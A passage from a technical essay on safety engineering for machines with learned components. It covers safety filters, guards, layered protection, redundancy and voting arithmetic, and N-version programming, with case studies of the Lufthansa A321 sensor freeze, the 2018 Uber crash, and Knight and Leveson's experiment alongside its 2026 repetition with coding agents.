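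Training the policy with the filter in place can recover the lost performance, because the policy learns which commands the filter allows. *SAGE* reached a 71 per cent success rate this way, with fewer collisions than before. Zhang and colleagues trained their humanoid's policy through its filter and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward in a walking task, with a safety rate of 99.95 per cent. But they gave the policy no separate reward for safety, so it may rely on the filter to correct dangerous commands. Removing the filter later because of the good safety record would repeat the mistake the Therac-25's makers made with its interlocks.

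### When the limiter takes over the behaviour

TR 5469 warns that a component under simple limits may merely imitate the limiter. The robot with a fixed cap of 1.2 metres per second is an example. If its policy would set a speed of 3 metres per second in an open hall and 2 in a corridor, the cap holds it to 1.2 in both, so a much cheaper controller would have done as well.

Much of this objection does not apply to a limit that depends on the state, because such a limit restricts the policy only when the margin is small. In Agarwal's tests, the filter changed about a quarter of the commands, so the policy was in control most of the time. However, the state has to include speed. TR 5469 notes that limiting the output as a function of the input is usually wrong for systems that respond with a delay. Data centre operators can use a permitted range of water temperatures because the equipment has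 time to react, whereas a vehicle needs a range that narrows as it speeds up.

Barrier filters can still cause unwanted behaviour. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list three kinds: the system may settle at a point other than its goal, circle endlessly, or drift away without limit. The first can happen when a robot's goal is straight behind a pillar. The policy commands the robot forward, the filter cancels the forward motion, and the robot stands in front of the pillar indefinitely. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together to remove such resting points, but their method covers only linear systems with linear controllers. Getting stuck delays a wheeled robot, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its designer has to show that the filter leaves it a safe way to keep moving.

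### Guards with and without AI

Bloomfield and Rushby divide systems into two classes because some supervisors, or guards, need learned perception to know the system's state. The guard in an assuredly guarded system uses no AI for perception or action, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The guard in an unassuredly guarded system depends on AI, typically to perceive its surroundings.

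The drone that must stay within its permitted airspace, or geofence, belongs to the first class, because conventional navigation can locate it and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The guard must allow for inertia, because a fixed-wing drone cannot stop at the boundary. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, it turns with a radius of about 71 metres. A drone heading straight for the boundary must therefore start its turn at least that far away, plus 20 metres for each second of delay. A wind of 5 metres per second towards the boundary carries it about 28 metres further during the turn. The guard also depends on its position signal, so the designer must decide what the guard does if it loses the signal.

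A self-driving car belongs to the second class if its guard checks planned movements against the same picture of the road that the main system uses. Engineers may prove that the check is correct, including its braking calculations, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, as has happened in real vehicles, the guard's calculation omits the pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of published schemes such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. A similar failure occurred in 6 of 624 runs of Agarwal's experiment, where a language model misnamed the hazard and the filter guarded a different object, although its arithmetic was correct.

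One response is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler task. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, while a guard could treat everything as an unidentified object with a wide margin around it. This looks easier to get right, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is hard to prove, and differences between how the guard and the main system interpret the road can lead to false alarms.

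The other reply is to use a guard without AI and accept that it covers less. Automatic emergency braking is the usual example, although some versions use learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which braking could prevent.

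### Abrupt interventions and layers of protection

A guard with little information about its surroundings tends to intervene late and forcefully. In a car, sudden braking can throw passengers forward or cause the car behind to run into it, so the override is also a hazard. Starting earlier allows gentler braking but produces more false interventions, because many situations that look dangerous from far away end safely without intervention.

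Nuclear power stations address a similar problem with control, limitation and shutdown systems. The limitation system makes milder corrections, which keep shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers give the control and limitation systems different designs, and that a shutdown sometimes needs expert operators to complete it.

The robot facing a wall can have the same three layers. At 2.9 metres per second, its emergency brake has to start 2 metres from the wall. A middle layer that brakes at only 1 metre per second squared has to start at about 4.8 metres, and can use learned perception to check whether the object ahead is in the way. If the AI component slows the robot before that point, neither of the other layers acts. If the middle layer misses the object, the emergency brake still stops the robot, as long as it has its own distance sensor and can override both other layers.

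Limits set further from the point of harm can also reveal a problem before anyone is in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Breaching that limit doesn't in itself injure anyone, but each breach can be recorded. If one car does it often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the fault is probably in the design or in the argument that the design was safe.

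## Arranging redundant components and combining their outputs

An emergency brake with its own distance sensor can stop a robot when every other layer has missed an obstacle, but not if that sensor fails. A second sensor can serve as a backup, but the two will sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does when that happens.

### What to duplicate

A command depends on a sensor, a model, the computer that runs it, an actuator such as a motor or brake, and the power supply. Duplicating one of these protects only against failures of that part. Suppose the packing-station gripper has three networks that together give a wrong answer once in 3,000 grips, but all three use one camera, whose lens is too dirty once in 1,000 grips. The system then fails about four times in 3,000 grips, and a fourth network would hardly help because the camera causes three of those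 failures.

| Duplicated part | Failures it covers | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A broken or drifting sensor | Ice, glare or dirt on both sensors |
| Model | Errors that only one model makes | Inputs that both models get wrong |
| Computer | A crash or a faulty chip | Errors of the network that both computers run |
| Actuator | A seized motor or a leaking brake | A wrong command sent to both |
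| Power supply | A flat battery or a blown fuse | A short circuit in wiring that both share |

Running the same network on two computers can reveal faults in the computers but not errors in the network itself. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran a trained network on the same image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. If two copies of such a network give different outputs for the same image, the likely cause is a hardware fault, such as radiation changing a bit in memory.

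Airlines had to deal with a fault of this kind in November 2025, after an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that investigators linked the event to data corruption from intense solar radiation, and that Airbus named a malfunctioning flight-control computer as a possible contributing factor. Each A320-family aircraft has two of these computers. Radiation may corrupt only one of them, but a design weakness is present in every unit, so the remedy covered much of the fleet. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that operators had to replace units of the affected version before the next flight.

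### How many copies

The number of copies a system needs depends mainly on whether it can stop safely. Engineers call each complete chain from sensor to command a channel. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal which. Two channels are enough for a train, which can halt until someone finds the fault. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or two channels that each detect their own faults and switch themselves off. After one of three channels has failed, the remaining two can still detect a disagreement, but comparing them no longer shows which is wrong.

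Self-checking works well when a computer crashes but badly when a network is confidently wrong. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose using three or more differently designed components that each check themselves and stop their own output when they detect a fault. They believe the set's wrong outputs might count as a "safe fault". The car standard ISO 26262 includes three or more simultaneous independent faults in that category and requires no safety measures against them. But the standard applies the category to hardware, and extending it to networks assumes that they fail independently, which is the hardest part to show.

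deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, call for four modules to tolerate one faulty one. They borrow a method from distributed computing for groups in which a faulty member may send different answers to different members. Tolerating f such members takes 3f + 1 in total, so two faulty members require seven. The larger number is necessary because the modules have to reach agreement among themselves. If each sends one answer to a single trusted voter, three are enough to tolerate one fault. Their proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

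### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of three channels fails on one occasion in 100, so p = 0.01, and the failures are independent. A majority vote fails if two or all three channels fail together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

The 3 appears because any of the three channels could be the only one still working. The vote fails about 34 times less often than a single channel.

Real channels share some causes of failure. The simplest way to include them is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. Shared failures pass straight through the vote. The others have a probability of q = (1 − β)p in each channel and are treated as independent:

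P ≈ βp + 3q²(1 − q) + q³

With β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the rest is 0.00024, for a total of about 0.0012. The vote is now only about 8 times better than a single channel. With β = 0.02 it is 21 times better, and with β = 0.5 it is only twice as good.

No matter how many copies the designer adds, redundancy can't reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 1/β, where β is the fraction of failures that are shared. If a tenth of failures are shared, the limit is a factor of 10. Going from three channels to five, with a majority of three, lowers the failure probability only from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Making each of the original three channels ten times less likely to fail lowers it to 0.0001, as long as β stays the same.

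### Estimating the beta factor

An annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains checklists for scoring the safeguards in a system's design and procedures. The engineer uses the score to find a value for β. *Typical Common Cause?*, a post on industrial safety systems, suggests that many engineers skip the checklists and enter 2 per cent for β in their software.

Field data suggest that this default is often too low. In the Norwegian study *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated beta factors using about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities. Their values were higher than those in many other data sources.

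Beta factors for valves and pressure sensors are little guide to how often two neural networks will fail together, because networks in separate cabinets on separate power supplies can still have the same training data. Engineers can instead give both networks the same labelled test set and count the errors they share. Doran and Reif did this with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A small, fully connected network got 160 wrong, and a convolutional network, a type suited to images, got 42 wrong. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on fewer than one image on average, but they gave the same wrong answer on 19.

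Those 19 images are 45 per cent of the convolutional network's errors. Two fully connected networks that differed only in the precision of their internal values got 112 of the same images wrong, about three quarters of the better network's errors. Counts this small give only a rough estimate, and they apply only to the test set. Fog or a new kind of pen could increase the overlap, because an image that is hard for one network is often hard for another.

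### Missed hazards and false interventions

Suppose the gripper has sensors that detect a hand between its jaws. Each sensor misses a hand one time in 100, and reports a hand that isn't there in one grip out of 100. The table shows how the stopping rule affects both kinds of error. The figures in brackets assume that a tenth of the errors of each kind are shared.

| The gripper stops if | Missed hands per 10,000 hands | False stops per 10,000 empty grips |
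|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone, reports a hand | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two reports a hand | 1 (11) | 199 (189) |
| Both of two report a hand | 199 (189) | 1 (11) |
| Any two of three report a hand | 3 (12) | 3 (12) |

Letting either sensor stop the gripper protects fingers but nearly doubles the false stops. Requiring both to detect a hand before stopping reduces false stops but misses more hands than a single sensor would. The phrase "both must agree" is ambiguous, because it could also mean that both must agree the jaws are clear before they close, which is the safe rule. Describing the wiring is clearer, since two relays in series in the motor's supply let either one cut the current, while two in parallel must both open to cut it.

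Once a tenth of the errors are shared, adding a third sensor does not improve safety. A system that stops when at least two of three sensors detect a hand misses 12 hands, while one that stops when either of two sensors does misses 11. The third sensor does reduce false stops from 189 to 12. That may still justify its cost, since workers who face a false stop every few minutes are likely to look for a way to switch the sensors off.

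A majority vote gives false alarms and missed hazards the same weight. deVadoss and Artzt describe a car in which four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. They present this as a success because in their example the four are right. If the fifth module is right, the car hits a person. A designer who considers that far worse than needless braking can make the car stop when two of the five modules, or even one, identify a person, and accept the extra stops.

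### Classes, numbers and lists of objects

Class labels, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", are usually combined by majority vote, but there may be no majority. Three networks might label the same object a pedestrian, a cyclist and an animal. All three labels are reasons to brake, so a vote on whether to brake would be unanimous. deVadoss and Artzt recommend reducing outputs to a common set of decisions in this way before voting.

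When two classifiers disagree, the result is "undecided". Doran and Reif required their fully connected and convolutional networks to agree, which reduced the number of wrong answers to 19, from 42 for the convolutional network alone, but left 158 images undecided. The convolutional network alone had classified 135 of those correctly. A post office can send undecided letters to a clerk, but a vehicle that checks ten images a second, with the same rate of disagreement, would face an undecided image about every six seconds.

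Adding the networks' scores for each digit and choosing the digit with the highest total always gives an answer. For two convolutional networks, requiring the networks to agree left 21 wrong answers and 46 undecided images. Adding the scores left no images undecided but gave 37 wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 42 from the better network alone. This method suits a system that has to act on every input, but the system then gets no warning when the networks disagree.

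When the components output numbers, the median is safer than the mean, because a single bad value can shift the mean by any amount. For the earlier grip forces of 20, 25 and 90 newtons, the median is 25 and the mean is 45. The median can still be a bad choice when there are two good answers. If one planner steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle, another steers 10 degrees right, and a faulty one steers straight into it, the median is the faulty output.

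A voter that compares numbers also needs a threshold for how far they may differ before it rejects one. If the threshold is too low, normal variation shuts down good channels, and if it is too high, errors get through. A threshold calculated from sensor tolerances, like Boeing's for MCAS, is sounder than a round number.

Lists of objects are harder to combine because the system first has to work out which entries describe the same thing. If a camera places a pedestrian 20 metres away and a radar places her at 21.5 metres, a rule that matches objects up to 1 metre apart will record two objects with one vote each, and a two-vote requirement will then delete both. A 3-metre rule would match them, but it might also merge two people walking 2 metres apart. To avoid losing anyone, the designer can keep every object that any sensor reports, but the vehicle will then also brake for reflections.

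### Timing and the voter

Two correct channels can disagree because they measure at different moments. A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second covers 1 metre in 50 milliseconds, so two sensors that take their readings 50 milliseconds apart will give distances to the wall that differ by 1 metre. The voter has to correct for the time difference or use a wider threshold for disagreement.

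A voter has to wait for the components' answers. If three networks take 80, 90 and 250 milliseconds, a voter that needs all three answers takes 250 milliseconds, while one that acts when the first two agree usually takes 90. A machine moving at 20 metres per second travels 3.2 metres in the extra 160 milliseconds. The designer should set a deadline and decide how the voter treats a missing answer. If the machine can stop safely, a missing answer should count as a vote to stop.

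If the voter fails, the whole system fails, even if every channel works. In the example with independent channels, a voter that fails on one occasion in 1,000 raises the failure probability from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and most of the benefit of redundancy is lost. Engineers therefore want a voter simple enough to verify fully, such as a few relays or a short program. A neural network that learns to combine the channels may be more accurate, but it makes the system depend again on a single component that is hard to verify.

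deVadoss and Artzt describe a protocol that lets the modules agree without a central voter, in three rounds of messages. Something still has to turn the agreement into a single motor command. Sometimes the machine can do this mechanically. If each of two channels controls its own brake on its own pair of wheels, either can slow the vehicle, and no voter is necessary.

### Two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321

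On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board left Bilbao and went into an uncommanded descent near Pamplona. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, records that the first sensor's angle stayed at 4.2 degrees from 07:56 and the second's at 4.6 degrees from 07:57. The manufacturer concluded that both had frozen during the climb; the third sensor kept working.

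The flight computers protect the aircraft from stalling by lowering the nose when the angle of attack is too high. The faster the aircraft flies, the lower the angle at which this protection starts. At 08:03:52, when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the threshold was 4.2 degrees, and the computers were calculating an angle 0.3 degrees above that. They pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. It descended from just below 31,000 feet at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

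The frozen sensors outvoted the correct one only after the dive had begun. The computers compared all three values but used only the first two sensors in their calculations as long as they accepted both. They rejected the third sensor at 08:04:54, 62 seconds after the protection took effect.

The computers rejected any sensor that differed too much from the mean of all three, which favoured the two frozen sensors over the correct one. Suppose both frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so the frozen sensors are 1 degree away from it and the correct one is 2 degrees away. Whenever two sensors give the same wrong value, the correct one is twice as far from the mean and reaches the threshold first. Taking the median would not have helped, because the median was also a frozen value. Checking how each sensor's readings changed over time might have helped, since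 a vane that gives the same angle through seven minutes of climbing is suspicious even when another vane gives the same reading.

The pilots had to hold the control stick back for almost an hour. After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, they switched off the air data unit connected to the second sensor. The computers had already rejected the third sensor, so they had only one left and turned the protection off. A month later, Airbus issued a procedure telling crews to switch off two of the three units in such a case, deliberately breaking the redundancy to disable a protection that has gone wrong.

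Two of these vanes had frozen together before, on an A320 flight from Perpignan in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the sensors while workers were rinsing the aircraft, then froze during the flight. A lasting remedy required better monitoring. A directive published by the US Department of Transportation required software that could better detect several blocked sensors at once, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade. The FAA put the cost at up to $8,225 per aircraft for 1,250 US aircraft, or about $10.3 million.

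### The Uber test car

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, and none of them reported a fault. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software combined the sensors' data to classify each object and then predicted its path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

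| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
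| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was walking steadily across the road, pushing a bicycle. Each time the software gave her a new label, it had only a single position for her and could not determine her direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

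At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The class and the position are separate outputs, so doubt about one does not justify discarding the other.

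Concern about false alarms made the outcome worse. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. During that second it gave no alert to the operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. When the delay ended, the design allowed maximum braking only if braking that hard could prevent the collision, so the car planned only to slow gradually.

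The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving.

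### Costs

Extra channels don't always need much extra computing. On Doran and Reif's hardware, the convolutional network took 328 microseconds per image and the fully connected one took 8. Adding the smaller network as a check increased computing time by about 2 per cent and more than halved the wrong answers, though the undecided images are a drawback. The need for training data can be a bigger obstacle. When Doran and Reif divided 60,000 training images between two copies of a convolutional network and added the copies' scores, the pair got 99.57 per cent right, against 99.58 per cent for one network trained on all the images. A designer who wants the second network to add accuracy may need more data.

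Hardware takes up space and uses power. Uber removed the third row of seats from its test cars to make room for computers and other equipment. Suppose an electric car uses 5 kilowatts on average in city traffic and its driving computer uses another 0.5. Adding two more of these computers would raise the total from 5.5 to 6.5 kilowatts and reduce the range by about 15 per cent. In a small drone, the weight of extra computers also shortens the flight.

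More units also mean more repairs. If each unit fails once in 1,000 days, a set of three needs a repair about every 333 days. Someone also has to notice the failure. If one of the gripper's three hand sensors dies and never reports a hand, the two-of-three rule requires both remaining sensors to detect it. With independent errors, missed hands then rise from 3 to 199 per 10,000, about twice as many as with a single working sensor. The gripper therefore has to test each sensor regularly, for example by moving a dummy hand between the jaws at the start of every shift, and must not run if any sensor fails to respond.

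## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

A beta factor measures how many failures two channels share, but it doesn't explain why channels with separate parts and developers share any. Software engineers have faced this question since 1978, when researchers proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and a voter takes the majority of the programs' outputs.

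One obstacle to N-version programming was cost, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The other obstacle, which cheaper code does not remove, is that the method assumes separately written programs fail independently.

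### Hard inputs

An input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time, but the program's failures can still be described with probabilities. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that this is because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, include a second source of uncertainty, since nobody knows in advance which mistakes a team will make.

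They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of x. A program chosen at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

Now take two programs from teams that have never met. On any one input, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because neither team's work affected the other's. Averaging over the inputs gives

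P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. If the failures were independent, the risk of failing together would be (E[θ])² alone, so the variance of the difficulty is the extra risk. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

Suppose a program has 99 per cent easy inputs and 1 per cent hard ones:

| Inputs | Share | One program fails | Both programs fail |
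|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All | 100% | 0.006 | 0.0025 |

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability 0.006 squared, or about 0.000036. The true probability is about 70 times higher, because when the first program fails, the input is probably hard for the second program too. The second program fails in about 42 per cent of those cases, compared with 0.6 per cent of all cases.

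The formula also shows that better programming reduces joint failures mainly by reducing failures on the hard inputs. Halving the failure rate on those inputs would cut the chance of a joint failure from 0.0025 to a quarter of that, whereas making failures on the easy inputs ten times rarer would leave it at 0.0025.

If a fraction θ of all programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three programs fails on it with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, this averages 0.005 over all inputs, hardly better than the 0.006 for a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would be 0.0001. When more than half of all programs get an input wrong, voting makes failure more likely because the majority is usually wrong. If θ is 0.6, a single program fails with probability 0.6, a vote among three with probability 0.65, and a vote among five with probability 0.68.

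These results are averages over all the pairs or triples that programmers might have produced, and a particular pair or triple can do much better or worse. Estimating θ takes many programs written to one specification, so two finished programs are not enough. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that there was little evidence about which values of θ are realistic.

### Different methods with different hard inputs

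Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that work in different ways. If teams using method A have difficulty θ_A(x), and teams using method B have θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance takes the place of the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

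Suppose two teams each write a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. One team derives a formula, which may go wrong when the points lie almost in a line. The other team's program searches for a suitable circle by trial, which may go wrong when the points only just fit. If each method fails half the time on a different 1 per cent of inputs and once in 1,000 elsewhere, both programs fail together on about one input in 91,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on about one in 28,000. Two programs that both used the formula would fail together on about one in 400.

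A second method can therefore be worth having even if it fails more often. If the search method had trouble with 2 per cent of inputs instead of 1, its failure rate would nearly double, but the mixed pair would still fail together about 150 times less often than two programs based on the formula. The designer should ask which inputs the second program gets wrong, as well as how many.

The same reasoning holds for hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood generalised an earlier model of redundant hardware and also concluded that deliberately different components can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The two vanes that froze on the Lufthansa A321 were exposed to the same difficult condition, and a third vane of the same type would have been exposed to it too.

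*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes between natural diversity, in which teams are free to work as they like, and forced diversity, in which a higher design authority requires them to work differently. Forced diversity is harder to design because the designer has to work out what makes some inputs hard and then prescribe methods that tend to fail on different inputs. For example, requiring teams to use different programming languages does little if the difficulty comes from the geometry of the problem.

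Littlewood and Miller showed that different development decisions make different behaviour likely. For certain systems that need only one working version, they also found the best way to distribute development methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no comparably simple rule, except under conditions that nobody can check in practice. The covariance is also hard to check. It can be estimated only after people have written enough programs with each method, so a designer who aims for a negative covariance cannot claim it in advance.

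### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

By the mid-1980s, aircraft and railways already depended on diverse software. The slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 had two different control programs, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind such systems, that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

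Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for part of a hypothetical missile defence system. The program received up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle, and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from a six-page specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of the programs.

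All 27 programs passed and then ran on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from the corresponding value in a thoroughly tested reference program. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about 20 years to occur in service.

Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs. The paper does not give the number expected if the programs had failed independently, but its failure rates imply about 126, a tenth of the actual number. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

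Contact between the students probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because these faults appeared in programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest. These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

Some of the shared faults were gaps in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in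 exact arithmetic but not after rounding. That fault made programs fail together only eight times, so programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They said that calculations assuming independent failures may overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but they did not claim that the method doesn't work. They also pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on luck to make components different. They suggested that software might need similar techniques.

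### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the study for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* contains their objections and Knight and Leveson's answers.

The critics mainly argued that better development practice would have prevented the shared failures. They called the students' methods casual and the testing inadequate, and contrasted the results with a UCLA experiment on six programs in six languages. The UCLA teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and found only one identical pair among them.

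Knight and Leveson replied that this count was the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not published failure rates. In the 1986 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA programs had less room to differ, because their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. The 1986 programs were also much more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported a failure rate, failing on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs.

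Joseph also objected that a vote fails only when a majority of the programs give similar wrong answers. If their answers all differ, the voter can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. That is true for an aircraft, but not for the Gothenburg signals, which can turn red. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished between giving a wrong answer and giving none, but counted both as failures because they assumed that no safe state was available.

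The strongest support for the 1986 result came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The developers used methods similar to those the critics recommended, yet the group that analysed the programs, which included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that they failed independently. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the journal paper on the experiment (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Better development practice may reduce shared failures, but the critics had no data showing that it makes failures independent.

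Redundancy still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program from the 1986 experiment and 0.00004 for a vote among three, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been more than 600 times lower. Someone who needs a tenfold improvement might reasonably accept such a vote, provided its failure rate was measured and not calculated by multiplying the failure rates of the individual programs.

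The failure rates required of the most critical systems are too low to measure by testing. Failures that could destroy an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take a single computer 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built components fail independently at such levels, and that the arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace an experiment. Protection systems that act only on demand often have easier targets. Littlewood and colleagues report that the regulator accepted one failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England. A few thousand realistic tests can support that figure.

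### The repetition with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Coding agents are systems that use a language model to write, run and correct programs. Five agent systems, with 23 models between them, each had to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

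| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs again failed together more often than expected by chance, by a factor of 3.7 instead of 10. That factor can mislead because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 20. Voting cut the agents' programs' failures to about a third, a smaller improvement than for the students' programs.

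The published totals fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and most of the other failures are scattered. On each of those inputs, the difficulty as Eckhardt and Lee define it (the share of programs that fail) is 18/48, or 0.375. The formula for a vote among three programs then gives a failure probability of 0.32, or about 133 failures over the 419 inputs, close to the 131 that Ron and colleagues measured. These 18 programs came from different agents and were written in all three languages, so changing the language had not changed which inputs were hard.

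Ron and colleagues consider the voting results strong evidence for N-version programming with agents, and emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples (68 per cent) had no failures. But 27 of the 48 single programs (56 per cent) also had no failures, and any triple containing at least two of them must have none either. Such triples account for 10,296 of the 11,844. Voting removed every failure in only 1,548 of the other 7,000 triples.

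One bad program also inflates the improvement in the mean. It caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the mean for single programs drops from 387 to about 173. This program failed on 1 per cent of inputs, so it had roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 tests, and would have had about a one-in-37,000 chance of passing 1,000. Ten thousand tests would very probably have caught each of the 18 programs in the large group as well.

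Such tests require known correct answers, which Ron and colleagues took from a reference program. Developers without a reference program sometimes compare the versions' outputs and investigate only the disagreements. That method also relies on the versions failing independently, because it misses any mistake they all make.

#### What the specification contributed

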